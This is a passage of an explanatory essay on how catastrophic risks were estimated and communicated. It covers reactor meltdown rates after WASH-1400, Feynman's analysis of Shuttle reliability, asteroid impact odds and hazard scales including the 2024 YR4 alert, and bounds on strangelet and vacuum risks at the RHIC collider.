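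Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and a reactor began to lose its cooling water. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped. The accident combined an unplanned shutdown, a small leak of coolant and human error. WASH-1400 had listed all three as important contributors to the risk, and the Lewis panel had complained six months earlier that the commission's research and rules did not reflect this. The study's ranking of accidents would have helped at Three Mile Island, though the argument had been about its estimate of the total risk, which would not have.

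### Counting the meltdowns

American reactors have run for nearly 5,000 reactor-years since the study came out. If the study's estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years was right, the expected number by now was about 0.25, and the chance of at least one was 22%. The one meltdown that did occur, at Three Mile Island, therefore does not refute the estimate.

The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in the same period, long enough to expect one meltdown at the study's predicted rate. Excluding some smaller cases of damaged fuel, there have been five: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so the five were not independent events. If they had been, the chance of so many would have been about 0.4%, and the study's figure would look clearly too low. Counting three accidents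 instead raises the chance to 8%. The evidence against the figure is weaker still if Chernobyl is excluded, because it was a Soviet design that Rasmussen's team never considered.

The crude worldwide rate is one in 4,000, at the edge of the range the team gave. Whether the team's estimate counts as a success depends mostly on how to treat Fukushima, where a single cause disabled several supposedly separate defences. The Lewis panel had listed tsunamis among the common causes that needed attention.

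A count like this has other limits. The team studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to the rest. They also warned against projecting their figure to the year 2000, because they expected later reactors to be safer. Regulators demanded changes after Three Mile Island, so most of the record since then comes from reactors that differ from those of 1975. Analysts have also learned of failures that were little recognised at the time, such as leaking seals on cooling pumps. In a later study the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised caution about any core-damage figure below one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

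The comparison with meteors remains almost untested. It implied that an accident causing 1,000 early deaths would happen once in 100 million reactor-years. No reactor accident has killed that many people quickly in 20,000 reactor-years of operation. By the rule of three, that record shows only that the rate is probably below one per 6,700 reactor-years.

### Feynman and the Shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers at NASA had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers had put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, Feynman observed, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose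 only one.

Past flights supported the higher figure. The range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Many of those rockets were new designs whose faults had not yet been fixed, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets. He thought great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle had two such boosters, which doubled the chance of a booster failure on each flight.

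NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people. A NASA paper of February 1985 stated that because the Shuttle was manned, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The paper also explained that manned programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities, yet the engineers put the risk of failure a thousand times higher than the officials did. NASA had tried numerical methods before, and Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) describe early results that gave a very small probability of mission success. They found that the agency's use of such methods grew significantly only after *Challenger*.

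Feynman found the same spread of opinion about the Shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on the last flight:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

He made a rough estimate of his own. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Engineers had probably fixed most of the causes, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since a mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, the chance of a surprise was 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known, unfixed faults.

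*Challenger* was lost because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the boosters, past rubber seals called O-rings. Gas had partly burned through these seals on earlier flights. In one case it had eroded a third of the ring's radius, and since tests showed that a ring would survive a cut three times as deep, officials spoke of a safety factor of three. The Los Alamos physicists had used the same term for a margin they had calculated, but NASA officials were applying it to damage that the designers had never meant to happen. Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was designed not to crack at all.

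Each time a shuttle returned with damaged seals, officials became more confident about the next flight. All 24 flights before *Challenger* had returned safely, but by the rule of three, 24 successes cannot rule out a risk of 1 in 8. Feynman suggested that managers may have given their figure to assure the government of NASA's perfection and keep the agency's funding, or that they may have believed it, which would mean they communicated very little with their own engineers.

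NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights before retiring the fleet in 2011. The second was *Columbia* in 2003, after foam insulation broke off the fuel tank during launch and punctured a wing. Foam had hit Shuttles before without disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem, much as they had with the seals. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and 39% if the engineers' figure had been.

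For the early flights, even the engineers were probably too optimistic. After the *Columbia* accident, NASA analysts used a detailed risk model to estimate the chance of losing a Shuttle at each stage of the programme. They put it at about 1 in 10 per flight at the start and about 1 in 90 by the end. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013) reports that the risk changed in steps instead of falling smoothly, and sometimes rose when NASA gave up some safety margin for better performance. On these figures, NASA was a little lucky to lose only one Shuttle in the first 25 flights. Nobody could have made the same calculation in 1981, because the model includes what engineers learned from the two accidents.

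## Asteroid impacts: public hazard scales and the 3.1% warning of 2025

Asteroids have hit the Earth many times, so astronomers can estimate how often it happens, largely by counting craters on the Moon. In *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002) use a rate that implies an impact at least as powerful as that of a 1.7-kilometre asteroid about once every 670,000 years, or a chance of about 1 in 6,700 per century. An impact of that size could cause a global catastrophe.

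The impact odds reported in newspapers usually concern one asteroid on one date. In February 2025 NASA announced a 3.1% chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. Six days later the estimate had fallen to 0.004%. The asteroid was about 60 metres wide, so an impact could have devastated a city and the surrounding region, but it did not threaten the world.

### How astronomers calculate the odds

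A new asteroid appears in a telescope image as a dot or a short streak among the stars. Astronomers measure its position on several nights and look for an orbit that fits all the measurements. Because every measurement is slightly off, many orbits fit about equally well. These orbits start close together but spread apart over the years, mainly because small differences in speed put the asteroid further ahead or behind. By the date of a close approach, the possible positions may form a strip hundreds of thousands of kilometres long. The impact probability is the share of those positions that overlap the Earth.

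Suppose that the strip is a line 1,000,000 km long, that the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on it, and that the Earth, which is about 12,700 km across, sits somewhere along it. The probability of an impact is

12,700 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.3%.

New observations shorten the line to 250,000 km, and the Earth is still on it. The probability is now

12,700 / 250,000 ≈ 5.1%.

The impact probability has quadrupled, though the asteroid has not changed course. Further observations shorten the line of its possible positions to 50,000 km. The Earth is now beyond the end of that line, so the probability is zero.

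The rise to 5.1% did not make a further rise likely. When the line shrinks to a quarter of its length, the Earth has about one chance in four of staying on it. If it does, the probability rises from 1.3% to 5.1%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to zero, so the average is still 1.3%. The public mostly hears about asteroids whose odds rise at first, because the others drop to zero before anyone writes about them.

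In real calculations, the possible positions cluster around a best guess, and the strip curves. *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026) applies one method of allowing for the curve, called Partial Banana Mapping, to 2024 YR4. The calculated probability also depends on how much error analysts assume in each observation. For this reason, Chesley and colleagues warned that it could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, though the error was generally much smaller.

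An asteroid's path over the next few years is almost fixed, so the odds of an impact come almost entirely from uncertainty about that path. Telescopes can often remove that uncertainty within weeks, whereas the physicists at Los Alamos had no quick way to measure how nitrogen behaves at 100 billion degrees. Each large asteroid that astronomers find and track likewise reduces the chance of a surprise impact, though it doesn't change how often asteroids hit planets.

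### An alarm in 1998 and the Torino scale

On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the International Astronomical Union's announcement service for discoveries, reported that the asteroid 1997 XF11 would pass very close to Earth in October 2028. He told the press that a collision was unlikely but possible, and gave no probability. Newspapers around the world ran the story. The next day astronomers found the asteroid on photographs from 1990, and the longer record showed that it would miss by almost a million kilometres. Two NASA orbit specialists, Paul Chodas and Donald Yeomans, had meanwhile calculated from the original observations alone that the chance of a hit in 2028 was effectively zero.

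Those observations did leave some chance of a later impact. Chesley and colleagues list a 2 in 100,000 chance of an impact in 2040, which the old photographs also ruled out. That chance deserved attention because 1997 XF11 is the 1.7-kilometre asteroid mentioned above.

After the alarm, astronomers wanted an agreed way to tell the public how seriously to take such a prediction. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already proposed a hazard index. As Rayl (2005) recounts, he presented a revised version at a workshop in Torino, Italy, in 1999. The International Astronomical Union adopted it that year as the Torino scale.

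An asteroid's level on the scale depends on two quantities: the probability that it will hit, and the energy it would release, in megatons of TNT. Astronomers read the level off a chart that has one quantity on each axis. Mulligan and Chapman, in *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes*, stress that this chart is for specialists and science communicators. The public gets a whole number from 0 to 10, a colour and a description. In NASA's current wording, the levels mean roughly this:

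| Colour | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | Almost no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do much harm |
| Green | 1 | A routine discovery, with a collision extremely unlikely |
| Yellow | 2 | A somewhat close pass, with a collision very unlikely |
| Yellow | 3 | At least a 1% chance of local destruction |
| Yellow | 4 | At least a 1% chance of regional devastation |
| Orange | 5 | A serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation |
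| Orange | 6–7 | A serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe |
| Red | 8–10 | A certain collision, with local (8), regional (9) or global (10) effects |

The scale originally described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". According to MIT News, critics complained that the scale was frightening people, which Binzel called "the opposite of what was intended". In 2005 an International Astronomical Union working group changed the phrase to "meriting attention by astronomers" and added that new observations would probably bring the level back to 0, but it left the calculations unchanged.

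Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* quotes one description of how the old system looked to outsiders, in which NASA predicts an impact and withdraws the prediction the next day. Yeomans compared tracking an asteroid to forecasting where a hurricane will land. While the storm is far out in the Atlantic, forecasters cannot rule out a hit on Miami, but with more data they often can. With more data on an asteroid, astronomers can usually rule out an impact anywhere on Earth.

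### The Palermo scale

Chesley and colleagues wanted a finer measure for specialists, who have to decide which of many asteroids to spend telescope time on. Their Palermo scale compares the chance that a particular asteroid will hit with the background risk, which is the chance that any asteroid of at least the same power will hit before the same date. The formula is

PS = log₁₀ [*P* / (*f* × *T*)], with *f* = 0.03 × *E*^(−4/5).

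Here *P* is the impact probability, *T* is the number of years until the possible impact, and *f* is the yearly chance of an impact with an energy of at least *E* megatons. A score of 0 means the asteroid is as threatening as the background, and each whole-number step up or down changes the threat by a factor of ten. According to *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, a NASA guide, scores below −2 mean no likely consequences, scores between −2 and 0 merit careful monitoring, and positive scores generally merit some concern.

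When 2024 YR4 reached its peak of 3.1%, the possible impact was 7.84 years away. Astronomy's *Asteroid 2024 YR4’s odds of hitting Earth in 2032* gives its energy as 7.7 megatons. So

*f* = 0.03 × 7.7^(−4/5) ≈ 0.0059 a year, or once in about 170 years

*f* × *T* ≈ 0.0059 × 7.84 ≈ 0.046

PS ≈ log₁₀ (0.031 / 0.046) ≈ log₁₀ 0.67 ≈ −0.17.

On this calculation, even at its peak 2024 YR4 was only two-thirds as threatening as all the other asteroids combined that might have arrived by the end of 2032. But the background rate is doubtful. It comes from a simple curve that Chesley and colleagues fitted to estimates from 1994. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, a set of slides by the NASA orbit analyst Davide Farnocchia, gives an average gap of about 5,000 years between impacts of this size, 30 times longer than the curve does. With that figure, 2024 YR4 was 20 times as threatening as the background and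 would have scored +1.3, which moves it from the band for monitoring to the band for concern.

Having two scales has also confused the press. In July 2002 astronomers posted routine data on an asteroid called 2002 NT7. It was the first to get a positive Palermo score, but on the Torino scale it was near the boundary between 0 and 1, which meant no cause for concern. Some news media focused on the "first" and announced a likely disaster. Mulligan and Chapman compare this to calling a plane crash in the autumn of 2001 the worst transport disaster of the century. CNN switched to the Torino scale within hours, but the coverage stayed confused.

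### Apophis, 2004

The highest Torino rating so far is 4, which the asteroid now called Apophis reached in December 2004. Astronomers calculated a 2.7% chance that it would hit the Earth in April 2029. It is about 335 metres wide, enough to devastate a region. Asteroid Day's *LEARN Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System* gives its Palermo score at the time as 1.10, or about 13 times the background risk.

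The alert lasted only a few days. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how astronomers searched an archive and found images of Apophis from three months before its discovery. These images narrowed the range of possible orbits enough to rule out an impact in 2029. Small chances of a later impact remained for years, until new radar measurements in March 2021 allowed NASA to rule out any impact for at least a century. On 13 April 2029 Apophis will pass about 32,000 kilometres above the ground, closer than some satellites.

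At the time, a level 4 asteroid was still officially "meriting concern". The softer wording came four months later and first applied to a level 3 or 4 asteroid in 2025.

### 2024 YR4, date by date

The ATLAS survey telescope in Chile spotted 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid had passed the Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. It was already receding and growing fainter. NASA's probability of an impact in 2032 then changed as follows:

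| Date | Probability |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
| 27 January | 1.2% |
| Early February | 1.9% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

Three centres separately calculate the odds of an asteroid impact: one at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, one at the European Space Agency (ESA) and an Italian service called NEODyS. Their first figures for 2024 YR4 were within 20% of one another. Borzych (2025) reports in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* that ESA and NEODyS nevertheless rated it at Torino level 1, while NASA rated it at 0. Borzych, a US Air Force colonel seconded to NASA's planetary defence office, reviewed the episode for the agency. NASA moved the asteroid to level 1 two days after its discovery. Two or three asteroids a year reach that level, and most soon drop back.

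The estimated probability of this asteroid hitting Earth kept rising. In the third week of January, NASA put it at about 0.5%, NEODyS at 0.89% and ESA at 0.99%. The centres were using much the same observations but weighted them differently. The difference mattered because at 1% the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a United Nations-backed group of observatories and space agencies, must issue a warning about any asteroid wider than ten metres. The three centres met twice to compare their methods and decided, according to Farnocchia's slides, that "minor differences are okay, but 1% should be crossed at the same time".

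All three centres' estimates passed 1% on 27 January, and 2024 YR4 went straight from level 1 to level 3. Because the centres coordinated, there was no day on which one agency had raised the alarm and another had not. Coordinating also made the agreement between their figures weaker evidence that any of them was right, although each centre kept its own method.

On 29 January IAWN issued its first warning outside an exercise, giving a 1.3% chance of impact, and the United Nations passed it to member states the next day. At a meeting in Vienna on 4 February, Farnocchia showed simulations of how the probability might change as observers tracked the asteroid. It would most likely drop below 0.1%, but in the worst case it would pass 20%. The asteroid might also fade from view before observers could rule an impact in or out. They would then have had to wait for its return in 2028, four years before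 the possible impact.

NASA planners studied what they could have done in that case. A spacecraft sent to inspect the asteroid before 2028 would have had to launch in December 2025, and they concluded that nobody could build one in time. The space agencies' planning group met on 5 February and judged it premature to recommend any mission.

Astronomers meanwhile looked for older images, which had resolved the warning about Apophis within days. They found a faint streak from two days before the discovery, but nothing they trusted from 2024 YR4's earlier passes by Earth. They were wary of doubtful images because a single picture of the wrong object could have skewed the calculation. *2024 YR4* (2026) has since identified some possible images from 2016.

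Nobody could observe the asteroid from 9 to 15 February, around the full moon. On 18 February NASA added one new position from a telescope in the Canary Islands and one from New Mexico, and the impact probability peaked at 3.1% by NASA's estimate, 2.8% by ESA's and 2.3% by NEODyS's. The next day, observations with the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved ESA's figure, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). On 24 February IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance at 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000. ESA describes this rise and sudden fall as a well-understood pattern. It matches the toy example, with the Earth near one edge of the strip until the shrinking strip no longer included it.

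The peak also depended on which instruments were working. Radar measures an asteroid's distance far more precisely than a telescope image can. The Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico could have reached 2024 YR4 in the first days after its discovery, but it had collapsed in 2020. Specialists told Borzych that Arecibo's measurements would have had a reasonable chance of keeping the asteroid's rating below level 3. The public would then probably never have heard of it.

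An impact would have released 7.7 megatons of energy, about half as much as the Castle Bravo bomb. ESA expected "severe damage to a local region", and NASA compared the potential impact to the 1908 explosion over Tunguska, Siberia. A direct hit on a large city could have been among the worst disasters in history, but it would not have been a global catastrophe as defined here. Governments would also have had years to evacuate the area.

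### The Moon, and a check on the method

As the odds of an Earth impact fell, the odds of a Moon impact rose, because the asteroid's remaining possible positions lay closer to the Moon. The chance of a lunar impact on the same day in 2032 reached 3.8% that spring, and 4.3% in June 2025 after a last measurement by the James Webb Space Telescope. Such an impact could have affected spacecraft near the Moon and satellites around the Earth, but IAWN has no instructions to monitor lunar impacts.

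Most astronomers assumed that nobody would see 2024 YR4 again until 2028, but a team worked out that the Webb telescope might just detect it on two occasions in February 2026, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. Webb did detect it, and on 5 March IAWN's *2024 YR4* page gave the probability of a lunar impact as zero. The asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) also excludes any collision with the Earth for the next hundred years.

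The Webb images tested the calculations behind the warnings. Orbit analysts had predicted where the asteroid would be in February 2026 and estimated how far off they might be. It appeared half a standard deviation from the predicted position, well within their margin of error. One such result cannot prove that their error estimates are always sound, but it is direct evidence of a kind that the Reactor Safety Study never had for its factor of five.

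The fact that both asteroids will miss is much weaker evidence. If the figures of 2.7% for Apophis and 3.1% for 2024 YR4 were right, there was a 94% chance that both would miss, and if the figures were far too high, that chance was even greater. To check such odds the way one checks a weather forecaster's, astronomers would need hundreds of asteroids whose estimated chance of impact had reached a few per cent.

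### What the press made of it

Reporters often asked NASA why the probability kept changing. Some headlines presented each rise as growing danger, such as the Express's "NASA doubles chance of asteroid hitting Earth". Borzych's list of articles includes one from Tech Times that called the asteroid a "world-breaker", though a rock 60 metres across is far too small to destroy the planet.

The clearest error came from a redrawn map. Astronomers can draw a corridor across the globe showing where an asteroid would land if it were going to hit. An amateur put a fairly accurate one online. A newspaper then redrew it on another map, wrongly adding several countries to the corridor, and some smaller papers copied the mistake. NASA had asked other organisations not to publish corridors because they leave out the much larger region of space through which the asteroid could pass safely, which accounted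 for about 97% of the probability even at the 3.1% peak.

ESA advised its partners to point out that an impact chance of about 1% also meant about a 99% chance of a miss, which fits research showing that the framing of a risk affects how people judge it. ESA also published details slightly earlier than NASA, which held back at first because it feared overdramatising a risk that would probably go away. A few outlets took NASA's silence to mean it wasn't involved.

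Borzych judged the episode "generally a public relations success" and found most reporting factual. He was working for the office that had run the American response, so his judgment is partly a self-assessment. He interviewed 36 specialists and reviewed news articles and about 900 emails but did not survey the public, so his verdict covers what people were told more than what they understood.

Even if astronomers' odds are right, about 99 asteroids will reach 1% and miss for each one that reaches 1% and hits. Farnocchia's figure of 5,000 years between impacts of this size therefore implies a 1% warning about once every 50 years. Warnings at level 1 are already much more common, and most of the specialists Borzych consulted expect them to increase. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's planned NEO Surveyor space telescope should together increase asteroid discoveries about tenfold.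 Estimates of the extra level 1 warnings ranged from several a year to one a month.

### Arguments over the Torino scale

Chesley and colleagues listed several faults in the Torino scale when they proposed the Palermo scale. Because the Torino scale uses whole numbers, two nearly identical cases can get different levels, as happened when NASA and ESA rated 2024 YR4 differently on almost the same odds. The level also doesn't depend on how soon an impact might happen, so a possible impact in 90 days gets the same number as one in 90 years. Under the 2005 wording, levels 3 and 4 merit public attention if the encounter is less than a decade away, which partly addresses this problem.

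The scale gives a rating of 0, labelled "No Hazard", to any object with an impact energy below one megaton, even if it is certain to hit. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 released about half a megaton, so it would have been rated 0 even with a perfect forecast. It damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured over 1,500 people.

Chesley and colleagues complained that the scale gives too little weight to very large impacts. They suggested multiplying the probability of an impact by its energy, which gives a measure similar to expected deaths. For 1997 XF11, a 2 in 100,000 chance of an impact of about 240,000 megatons gives 4.9 megatons. For 2024 YR4, the peak 3.1% chance of a 7.7-megaton impact gives 0.24 megatons. By this measure 1997 XF11 was 20 times as serious, and its impact could have been a global catastrophe, yet it belonged at level 1 on the scale while 2024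 YR4 reached level 3.

Rumpf, Lewis and Atkinson (2016), in *Utilizing Risk to Define Thresholds for Impact Threat Response Actions*, object that both scales use energy as a stand-in for consequences. Energy is only a rough guide to harm, because the same explosion would do far more damage over a city than over open ocean.

Chesley and colleagues themselves defended the Torino scale, arguing that the features that make it awkward for specialists make it better for the public. Mulligan and Chapman pointed out that no other public hazard scale has two or three dimensions, and that few people can read a two-dimensional chart. They recommended that astronomers follow the example of seismologists and adjust the definitions out of public view. Seismologists had argued for years about how to measure earthquakes and officially dropped the Richter scale, while the public went on hearing a familiar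 number. But Mulligan and Chapman did want clearer advice about who should do what. The description of level 1 at the time called for careful monitoring, which was an instruction to astronomers and no use to anyone else.

Simplicity is a good reason for using whole numbers and leaving most remote possibilities at 0, but it doesn't justify ranking 2024 YR4 above 1997 XF11, since a scale that reversed them would be just as easy to read. A better defence of the ranking is that a 3% chance of impact in eight years may require evacuation plans, while a 2 in 100,000 chance in four decades requires only more photographs. That defence depends on the time left before the impact, which the Torino levels ignore.

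## The Brookhaven collider: upper bounds drawn from cosmic rays and the Moon

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, New York, collides gold nuclei head-on at nearly the speed of light. Physicists built it to create a quark-gluon plasma, an extremely hot state in which quarks, the constituents of protons and neutrons, move almost freely. In 1999, shortly before it was due to start, newspapers reported fears that it might destroy the Earth. The only direct test was to switch it on, so physicists looked for similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing such collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and the stars have survived.

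### Two letters and a committee

In July 1999 Scientific American printed a letter from Walter Wagner, who asked whether RHIC could make miniature black holes that would devour the planet. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in the same issue. He began with the Los Alamos calculation about igniting the atmosphere, according to *Disaster caused by Heavy Ion Collisions at RHIC?*, and then explained why black holes were out of the question. But he called it "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of a new kind of matter. He compared them to ice-nine, a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact.

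Wilczek also wrote that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible". *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that his comments nevertheless set off a surge of media inquiries. On 18 July The Sunday Times ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself to review the dangers. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered black holes, strangelets and a collapse of the vacuum. They concluded that all three were "firmly excluded by existing empirical evidence, compelling theoretical arguments, or both", and saw no reason to delay the collider. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999) gave the public Jaffe's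 summary that there were "no credible mechanisms" for a catastrophe.

Three theorists at CERN separately reached the same verdict in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999). CERN was planning a similar experiment, ALICE. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, sees a general difficulty here, because the people able to judge such an experiment are often directly or indirectly involved in it.

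### Black holes and an unstable vacuum

Two gold nuclei at RHIC collide with more total energy than particles in any earlier accelerator, but much less than a bat hitting a baseball. What matters is how tightly the energy is packed. A mass *M* inside a radius *R* becomes a black hole when

2*GM* / (*Rc*²) = 1,

where *G* is the strength of gravity and *c* is the speed of light. Busza and colleagues chose generous values for RHIC and reported a result of 10⁻²². Their own inputs, a mass equivalent to 10,000 billion electronvolts inside 10⁻¹⁵ centimetres, actually give about 3 × 10⁻³³. The apparent slip makes the danger look larger than it is, so it does no harm to their case, but it is an arithmetic error in a report about the safety of the planet.

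They also called it a "pipe dream" that any accelerator in the foreseeable future would produce strong gravitational effects. Two years later, as Johnson recounts, two teams of theorists showed that under certain assumptions the Large Hadron Collider, then under construction at CERN, could make black holes.

The vacuum scenario starts from the idea that empty space might not be in its most stable state. A violent enough collision could then tip a tiny region into a more stable one, and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Busza and colleagues thought theory alone could not give a compelling bound on this, so they used a calculation that Piet Hut and Martin Rees had made in 1983. Hut and Rees counted the cosmic-ray collisions that have happened close enough, and long enough ago, for their effects to have reached us. There have been about 10⁴⁷ between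 iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above. In ten years RHIC would cause about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei. If a natural collision is at least as dangerous as one at RHIC, the chance that RHIC would be the first to trigger the change is at most about

2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, but counting only gold nuclei still leaves roughly 10³⁵ natural collisions, far more than RHIC could ever produce.

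### What a strangelet would have to do

Protons and neutrons consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that matter also containing many strange quarks, a heavier kind, might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Ordinary nuclei would not simply turn into this strange matter, because many of their quarks would have to change at once. A small lump of strange matter is called a strangelet.

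A positively charged strangelet would be harmless on Earth, because it would repel other nuclei and gather a cloud of electrons, like an ordinary atom. A negatively charged one would attract a nucleus and absorb it. If it then captured electrons until it was negative again, it could absorb another nucleus, and the process could repeat without limit. Dar and colleagues write that this might end with the Earth compressed into a ball about 100 metres in radius, possibly after an explosion like a supernova.

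That could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to meet a nucleus, a collision could make such a lump, and the lump's most stable charge were negative. Busza and colleagues gave theoretical reasons to doubt each of these conditions. For instance, the fireball from a collision is far too hot for a loosely bound lump to condense in it easily.

They also cited two models fitted to data from Brookhaven's older, less powerful accelerator. One predicted one strangelet of a typical size per 10⁴³ collisions, and the other predicted one per 2 × 10²⁷. These predictions differ by a factor of 5 × 10¹⁵, but even at the higher rate, RHIC would have only about one chance in 10¹⁶ of making such a strangelet in ten years. That strangelet would also be positively charged, and a negative one is harder to make because it needs more strange quarks.

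The committee found the theory convincing by itself but admitted that physicists could not perfectly predict how so many quarks would behave together. Many people wanted firmer assurance. In a commentary in Nature, Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson wrote that the word "unlikely", however often repeated, "just isn't enough to assuage our fears".

### Counting collisions on the Moon

The Moon has no atmosphere to stop cosmic rays, and about 1.2% of the atoms in its soil are iron. Busza and colleagues used satellite measurements to estimate that iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei on the Moon about 10²⁸ times in five billion years. If each collision had a chance *p* of making a dangerous strangelet, the collisions should have made about 10²⁸ × *p* of them.

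Most would have broken up before they could do any damage. At RHIC, two nuclei with equal speeds meet head-on, so what they produce can be almost at rest. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, and the products fly on into the soil, where collisions would probably tear a strangelet apart. The committee assumed a formula for the strangelets' speeds and estimated that this made the Moon about a million times less effective than RHIC. That leaves 10²² × *p* dangerous strangelets. A single one would have consumed the Moon, so they took this number to be less than one, which makes *p* less than 10⁻²². For ten years of RHIC, the bound is

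2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻²² = 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

Everything depends on which lunar collisions count as equivalent to RHIC's. Busza and colleagues worked out four cases:

| Collisions on the Moon treated as equivalent | Upper bound for ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|
| Iron hitting iron, at lower energy than RHIC's | 1 in 50 billion |
| Very heavy nuclei hitting iron, at lower energy | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
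| Very heavy nuclei hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | No bound |

They preferred the top row, because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies and that iron is a reasonable substitute for gold. But the bound then depends on the theory it was supposed to back up. The bottom row matches RHIC most closely, though not exactly, since RHIC collides gold with gold. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, points out that if strangelets form only in collisions between two very heavy nuclei, the Moon gives no useful bound at all. Dar and colleagues made their own rough estimate from the Moon, using lead nuclei, and found only that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth in five years was below about one in a thousand.

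The bounds are also slightly weaker than they look. In a note added in 2015, Kent points out that if the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon was one, the Moon still had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is unsurprising even if the risk is as high as the stated bounds. By the 95% standard behind the rule of three, each bound should be three times higher.

### Looking for exploding stars

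Dar and colleagues noticed that the lunar argument would fail completely if strangelets always emerged nearly at rest relative to the centre of the collision. Those made at RHIC would then be slow enough to survive, while all those made on the Moon would be moving too fast. Most physicists expected the opposite, but the three wanted a bound that did not rely on that expectation. They therefore turned to a natural equivalent of RHIC's collisions in space, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet head-on with nearly equal energies.

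Such meetings are very rare, but a galaxy is big and old. They assumed that only the heaviest nuclei could make strangelets, and only at RHIC's energy or above. With *p* again as the chance per collision, they calculated the number left in space after ten billion years as

10⁻⁴¹ × *p* per cubic centimetre.

The gas that forms a star like the Sun comes from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so it would sweep up about 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets. One is enough to destroy the star, in an explosion resembling a supernova. A typical galaxy has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars. Spread over ten billion years, that means

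(2.5 × 10¹⁰) × (10¹⁶ × *p*) / 10¹⁰ = 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* explosions a year.

Astronomers see about five supernovae per thousand years in a galaxy of this size. Dar and colleagues reasoned that someone would have noticed if strangelets were adding half as many again, so strangelets must cause fewer than 0.0025 extra explosions a year. That requires *p* to be below 10⁻¹⁹. Multiplying this limit by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives 2 × 10⁻⁸, the bound of one in 50 million for ten years.

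If strangelets consumed stars slowly, they would produce extra light but no explosions to count. In the most pessimistic version of that case, the bound is a hundred times weaker. The bound also weakens quickly as collision energy rises. For ALICE, where nuclei would collide with about 30 times as much energy, the same method can only limit the risk to about one in a thousand over ten years. Dar and colleagues advised finding better arguments before ALICE started.

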